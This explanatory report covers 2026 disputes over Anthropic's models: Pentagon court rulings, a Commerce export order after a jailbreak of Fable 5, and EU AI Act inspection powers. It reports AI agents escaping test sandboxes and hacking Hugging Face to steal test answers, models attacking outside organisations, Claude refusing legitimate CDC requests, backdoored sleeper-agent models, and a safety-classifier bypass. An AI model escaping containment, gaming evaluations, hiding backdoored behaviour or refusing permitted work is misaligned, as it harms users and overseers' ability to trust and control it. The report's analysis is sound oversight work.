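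She held that section 3252 concerns hidden sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

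Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy or use Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao joined it. They held that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped the model "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

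The case depended heavily on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, so the law must require bad intent. The majority relied on dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests controls the product to deny a use of it, and the law does not require secrecy or malice.

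Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction becomes a supply chain risk once the Pentagon finds the restriction unreasonable. Her objection is hard to rebut, since SpaceX's limits on where Starlink works and how fast a terminal may move would also seem to be restrictions of this kind.

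The text gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item on its list. But the list opens with "sabotage", and readers normally take a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" to mean more of the same kind of thing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's description of the threats it meant to address does not fit the dictionary reading.

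The two rulings are partly compatible, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. Both reasons appear in Michael's memo. The evidence of retaliation is strong for Trump's order and for Hegseth's wider ban, which went far beyond what a purchaser needs. It is weaker for a narrow exclusion from military systems, which the Pentagon might well have wanted anyway. The courts also disagreed on procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards.

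On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

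### Contract, training and the off switch

Both disputes mixed up several ways a supplier can limit a product, and these ways give the supplier very different amounts of power over its customer.

| Type of limit | Starlink in Ukraine | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Terms that exclude use with weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
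| Design | Software that checks each terminal's location, speed and registration | Training that makes the model refuse some requests |
| Switching off | SpaceX can do it remotely at any time | Anthropic cannot do it once the model is on the Pentagon's systems |

The contract gave Anthropic very little control in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, on evidence the government did not rebut, that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. Claude Gov records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic cannot read them, and the system that produces them cannot block anything. If an officer had breached the contract by using Claude to search Americans' data, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all. It could then have sued or stopped supplying new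 models.

Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it also cannot access, alter or shut down the copy they run. The Pentagon first claimed otherwise. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude during a military operation, and on 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. A week later he wrote only about updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Even so, the D.C. Circuit's majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That fear has to rest on the model's training, which can make it stop helping without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

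Training can cause a model to refuse requests by accident or by design. In 2025, for example, Claude accidentally refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, presumably because questions about dangerous germs resemble questions about biological weapons. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's best argument is that the same thing could happen to an intelligence analyst at a worse moment, and the company's motives would make no difference to that analyst. But the Pentagon can find most such refusals by testing a model on realistic tasks before deploying it, and it already runs such tests.

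Deliberate alteration is a harder problem. Anthropic could in principle train the next Claude to behave well in tests and then fail at tasks the company disapproves of. It could not do this to a model already in service, because a deployed Claude does not change. The Pentagon decides when to replace it with a new model, after its own evaluation. But evaluation may not catch a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Rao had reason to call Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

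The problem with this argument is that it applies to every AI company. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and a supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" can hide a refusal just as easily as one that has not. The remaining issue is trust, and the Pentagon did have some reason to trust Anthropic less, since the company had named two lawful uses that it opposed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the match between an agent's interests and the principal's matters a great deal when the principal cannot check the agent's work. But a company that states its objections openly and repeatedly offers to help its customer move to a competitor is not acting much like a saboteur.

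The military operation mentioned in the majority's opinion is also weak evidence. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to another contractor. Press reports linked this to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop the operation or Claude's use in it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

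Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is more troubling for Anthropic. He said its leaders had offered to make exceptions to a ban if the Pentagon called to ask when the need arose. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would see it as having to call a company in San Francisco before acting. It would also have given Anthropic a say over individual operations, which the written ban did not.

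### How long the military kept using Claude

The military kept using Claude after Trump ordered it to stop. The Wall Street Journal reported that commanders used it the next day in the first strikes on Iran. Hegseth's announcement said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which meant until 27 August at the latest. In the first week of March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Press reports said the branches could request exemptions for critical work that had no alternative.

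It is unclear how much they had removed by then. Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos. At the time, other military agencies were under orders to remove Anthropic's older models.

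This long exit is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, though less than Ukraine depended on Starlink. The Pentagon had other suppliers. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with several companies, including Google and SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. The exit took time because Claude had to be removed from other contractors' software, replacements tested and staff retrained, much as one would expect from Tran's list of what it takes to leave a cloud provider.

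OpenAI's agreement allows all lawful uses, but the company said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called such a safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. If OpenAI's description is right, it may have more technical control over its models at the Pentagon than Anthropic had over Claude, because a company that operates the service can monitor it and block requests. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a supplier's contractual right to refuse than to its practical ability to do so.

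The government could exclude Anthropic and damage its business. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it in alarm. Despite this pressure, Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the government never obtained an unrestricted Claude. Hegseth might have forced Anthropic to give way by using the Defense Production Act, but he did not, and no court has decided whether the Act can compel a company to retrain a model or drop its terms. Washington had far more power over its supplier than Kyiv had, including export controls, which it used against two Claude models that June. But these powers were much better suited to stopping the use of Claude than to changing how it worked.

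### Who should set the limits?

One argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei, and Congress can forbid a lawful use of AI in war if it is wrong. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's majority, which wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks. Another argument is practical. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and an army cannot plan properly if each supplier interprets them differently. Thayer (2026) makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty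 for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Musk's decisions in 2022 support this view. He decided a question of war and peace alone, at short notice, based on his own guess about how Russia would react. Ukraine could not appeal his decision or plan for it.

Anthropic's restrictions differed in that they were in writing before the Pentagon began to rely on Claude, and they applied to kinds of use, whatever the operation. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a customer that dislikes such terms can refuse to sign. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

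The company also knows more than any general about how its model fails, and makers commonly warn against certain uses of their products.

"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government is often the first to decide what is lawful and may do so in secret. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it.

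The two sides are closer than the language of February suggested. Both accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else and that Anthropic may decline to sell. They disagree about whether, if a supplier declines, the government may label it a security risk and bar other contractors from using its product in their work for the military. The Pentagon's authority over war does not easily justify these measures, since ending the contract would have removed Anthropic's terms from the Pentagon's own operations. The Pentagon answers that Claude would still have reached it inside other companies' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with that, and noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

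## The American order that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon spent months trying to remove Claude from its systems. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable to all customers worldwide.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests and answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many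 harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a jailbreak, or a way past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

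Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and carried criminal and civil penalties. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, but its older models kept running.

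The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic had refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

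Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, took part in the talks, while Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this helped reduce friction, according to an article in Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

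| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can restrict access again.

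### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality, so a French student in Boston looks much like any other user there. Even a passport would not always show whether a user counted as foreign, because the export rules do not treat green card holders and people with certain protected statuses as foreign.

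Business customers were harder still, because an American company might have foreign employees using its account, or might have built Claude into a product with users of its own. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a worldwide shutdown as the "path of least resistance" for a service that so many customers share. Anthropic had no notice, and every mistake risked a penalty. With several weeks' notice, it could perhaps have collected documents from some customers and kept serving them.

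The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. It covered the organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was easier to administer and probably fitted the risk better, since Russian military intelligence is unlikely to gain access through, for example, a Canadian engineer at an American power company.

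### The legal route to the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which it also used to stop TSMC's sales to Huawei. BIS usually publishes its rules so exporters can check whether they need a licence.

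An "is informed" letter is faster. BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader restriction. The breadth of the June order was new, since the earlier letters concerned particular customers.

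Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the department impose interim controls, for example by telling a company that it now needs an export licence, according to the text on FindLaw. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

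Under the "deemed export" rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. If a Canadian engineer in California studies the plans of a controlled machine, the law treats this as an export to Canada. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because people can learn sensitive technical information by working in a laboratory.

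For the order to be lawful as applied to an ordinary foreign customer, four things have to be true:

1. The model, or something it produces, is an item that the regulations cover.
2. Letting the customer use the model releases or transmits that item.
3. The customer is abroad, or is a foreign person inside the United States.
4. BIS had valid grounds to require a licence.

The customer's location and nationality are simple legal questions, even if they were hard for Anthropic to check. Lawyers have raised doubts about everything else on the list.

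### Does using a hosted model export it?

A foreigner who obtained the weights of Fable 5 would have the model itself, and sending the weights abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But the weights stay on servers, and customers receive only the model's answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, therefore concludes that a control on the weights alone would affect few people other than some of Anthropic's foreign employees.

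The case against the order depends on the meaning of "release". Under the federal regulation *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable does not reveal its weights, architecture or source code, so nothing that makes up the model has been released.

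BIS has taken a similar view of other software. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code, and they are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The vote is reasonable evidence of what legislators thought, but a vote by one chamber does not settle what a 2018 law means.

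The best argument for the order is that the model's answers can be exports of controlled information. The regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a customer in Moscow, that code would have left the United States just as if an engineer had emailed it. Nobody can review millions of answers before they go out, so the safeguards are the only barrier, and Amazon had just found a way past them. On this argument, the government therefore has to control access to the model. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least "facially plausible", but says a blanket ban would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

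The government can also point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities this way without access to its weights, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late.

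The Harvard Law Review essay responds to the arguments about both answers and distillation. Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying any dangerous answers or any controlled items that they might help someone build. BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not a release. On distillation, the essay compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. This comparison only partly answers the government, because the exception concerns foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export.

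The essay also suggests that Fable might escape the regulations because they exempt widely available software. That suggestion is difficult to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has published software that customers never receive.

The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing misuse by those countries. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that fear to justify a rule against all foreigners. The government could answer that a Russian agency can open an account through someone in Canada, though the agency could also do so through someone in the United States.

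The law on emerging technologies also creates a procedural problem. It allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to" an interagency process whose rules require public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be correct for "is informed" letters in general, but it is doubtful for this section of the Act, which seems to require the identification first. If so, the military intelligence regulation would have to support the whole order.

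It is not obvious that other laws would have served the government better. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. The president also has emergency powers over foreign transactions, which the Treasury has used to stop some cloud services to Russia. However, Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. That would at least tell companies in advance which abilities worried the government.

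One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and described the harm to its business as "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its complaint also called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic had put the model on sale only three days before the shutdown, so the claim of harm looks exaggerated, but the legal argument does not depend on it. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, apparently before any judge had ruled on them.

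### What the government has disclosed

The public learned the terms of the order mainly from Anthropic's statement and from copies of the letter that Reuters and Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick mentioned the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models, but he did not describe the jailbreak or say which military uses he had in mind.

At the July hearing, Kessler declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and is also part of the Commerce Department.

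The government has not explained what CAISI found before 12 June, if it had examined the jailbreak by then. It also has not explained what standard Fable 5 failed, or why it acted only against Anthropic when other models had comparable abilities. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions on these points. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

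Other explanations soon circulated. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A single source reported that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with the company, according to Hoefer.

The quick settlement and the government's treatment of OpenAI suggest that the order was not mainly revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though some people suspected revenge and Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order. OpenAI had better relations with the administration, but on 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request.

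### Why a doubtful order worked at once

Anthropic is an American company, and its executives and most valuable assets are within reach of American courts. It had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation above $900 billion, and could hardly risk a criminal case. TSMC had obeyed an American export rule in 2020 because it depended on American machines, but the government did not need leverage through suppliers to make Anthropic comply.

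Anthropic also kept the weights of both models on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled, so a small number of people could end the service everywhere. R Street argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. A hosted model's servers are such a chokepoint, at least for a government that wants to stop the model altogether. R Street's argument is stronger against Lutnick's actual order, which was to separate foreigners from Americans. No company could have shut down a model everywhere if its weights were already public.

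The last condition was Anthropic's decision to comply. It had sued over the supply chain designation in March, but this time it obeyed and negotiated, while publicly calling the order disproportionate. If it had kept serving foreigners, the government would have had to seek penalties or go to court, and a judge might have had to decide whether using a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic believed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, and Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier. That made defying the order awkward, even though the company thought this process was unfair.

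Courts were too slow to make much difference. In March, Anthropic waited 17 days for a judge to suspend the Pentagon's measures, which is quick for a federal court. The export controls lasted 18 days, so if Anthropic had sued on 12 June and won just as quickly, it would have gained one day. While the order lasted, the threat of penalties mattered more than whether the order was lawful.

The order may have lasting effects on other companies. On 2 June President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. Companies facing that threat are not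 very free to decline. But the threat would be weaker if a court held that hosted access is not an export, so BIS may prefer to avoid a ruling on the question.

### How other governments responded

Britain had some reason to expect an exemption. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and was evaluating the models when it lost access. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, and the White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

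The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need controls but objected to discrimination against allies. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Anthropic had recently been discussing giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. After the order, the Commission had to discuss access with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

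G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

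Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the shutdown had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". The immediate damage was limited, because Europeans had used Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Anthropic's older models. It would have been much worse if European hospitals or banks had already relied on Fable 5. Europeans learned that alliance with the United States did not guarantee even a warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the American government had made Anthropic cut off allies, although it insists that no supplier should be able to do this to the United States.

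Allies regained access slowly. The 26 June list covered only American organisations, and in early July Anthropic and the administration were still working on access for partners in more than 15 countries. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

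### What the government could not do

The government could stop Fable 5 but needed Anthropic to fix it by training the new classifier. Lutnick's order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models during that work, and Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include some of the researchers needed for the fix. The order also interrupted the British evaluation, so for two weeks fewer qualified people could study a model that officials considered dangerous.

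Officials also needed help judging how serious the jailbreak was. After Amazon found it, Anthropic tested other models and reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order to Anthropic could not restrict. If those results are right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers.

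Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's account of the agency's opinion. Even strong safeguards can have a serious gap. Officials may reasonably have worried that someone who had found a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards would find a more serious one, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model.

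Hoefer describes the underlying disagreement as one between two tests for control. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of what other tools can do. The first test better shows whether an order will reduce harm, but it requires detailed, current knowledge of many models. A government without that knowledge will find the second test easier to apply, and would then have grounds to restrict almost any frontier model.

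In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government could overrule Anthropic but depended on others for much of the information it needed to do so well. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the resulting changes of policy as bad for security and investment. The settlement addressed the government's shortage of information. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. The government had used its power to stop a model as leverage to get better access for inspecting the next one, although the promises were Anthropic's own commitments and no statute required them.

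## Who may inspect frontier models in Europe and the United States

The settlement over Fable 5 gave American officials better access to Anthropic's models, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. Under an EU statute, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to any general-purpose model on the European market, including its weights, and to fine a company that refuses. Yet by early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only written questions. By then, Anthropic had invited in six researchers from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and given them access much like that of its own employees.

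### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the "providers" of general-purpose AI models, who are usually the developers. The European Commission explains in its guidance that the rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

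Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's unusually strong capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. The Commission can add other models to the category. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

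- test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more questions.

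### What the Commission can demand

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers come from four articles of the Act, including Articles 92 and 93.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | When the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
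| 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal of any of the above |

Article 92 mentions access through the ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. A request can cover the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can access. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, which could reveal behaviour that ordinary questions would miss. The Commission can also make the company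 switch off any logs of what the evaluators do. This is useful because a company that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and keep a model off the market if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the American letter that stopped Fable 5, though it would apply only in the EU.

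All of these powers depend on the company's cooperation. The Act does not let Commission officials enter a data centre in Oregon and copy the weights. If Anthropic refused access, the Commission could fine it and bar the model from the European market, but it would learn nothing more about the model by doing so.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* depends on T, the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

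maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the €15 million figure matters only for smaller companies. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the official text does not include one. A company that refuses evaluators access risks the full 3%.

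OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, which would cap a fine decided in 2026 at roughly $390 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would bring in $40 billion and raise the cap to $1.2 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the same quarter was $10.9 billion, or about $1.2 billion every ten days.

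Losing the European market is probably a more serious threat than a fine, which is at most 3% of turnover. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose up to that share every year it stayed away.

How well a fine deters concealment also depends on how likely the Commission is to discover it. If the maximum fine is $1.2 billion and the chance of discovery is one in twenty, the expected fine for concealing an incident is at most $60 million. Hiring more inspectors would probably deter concealment more than raising the maximum fine.

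### AI agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests, and in September Google reported something similar about Gemini.

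Not all of these incidents reached the Commission through the reports the Act requires. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had never filed the required report on this incident.

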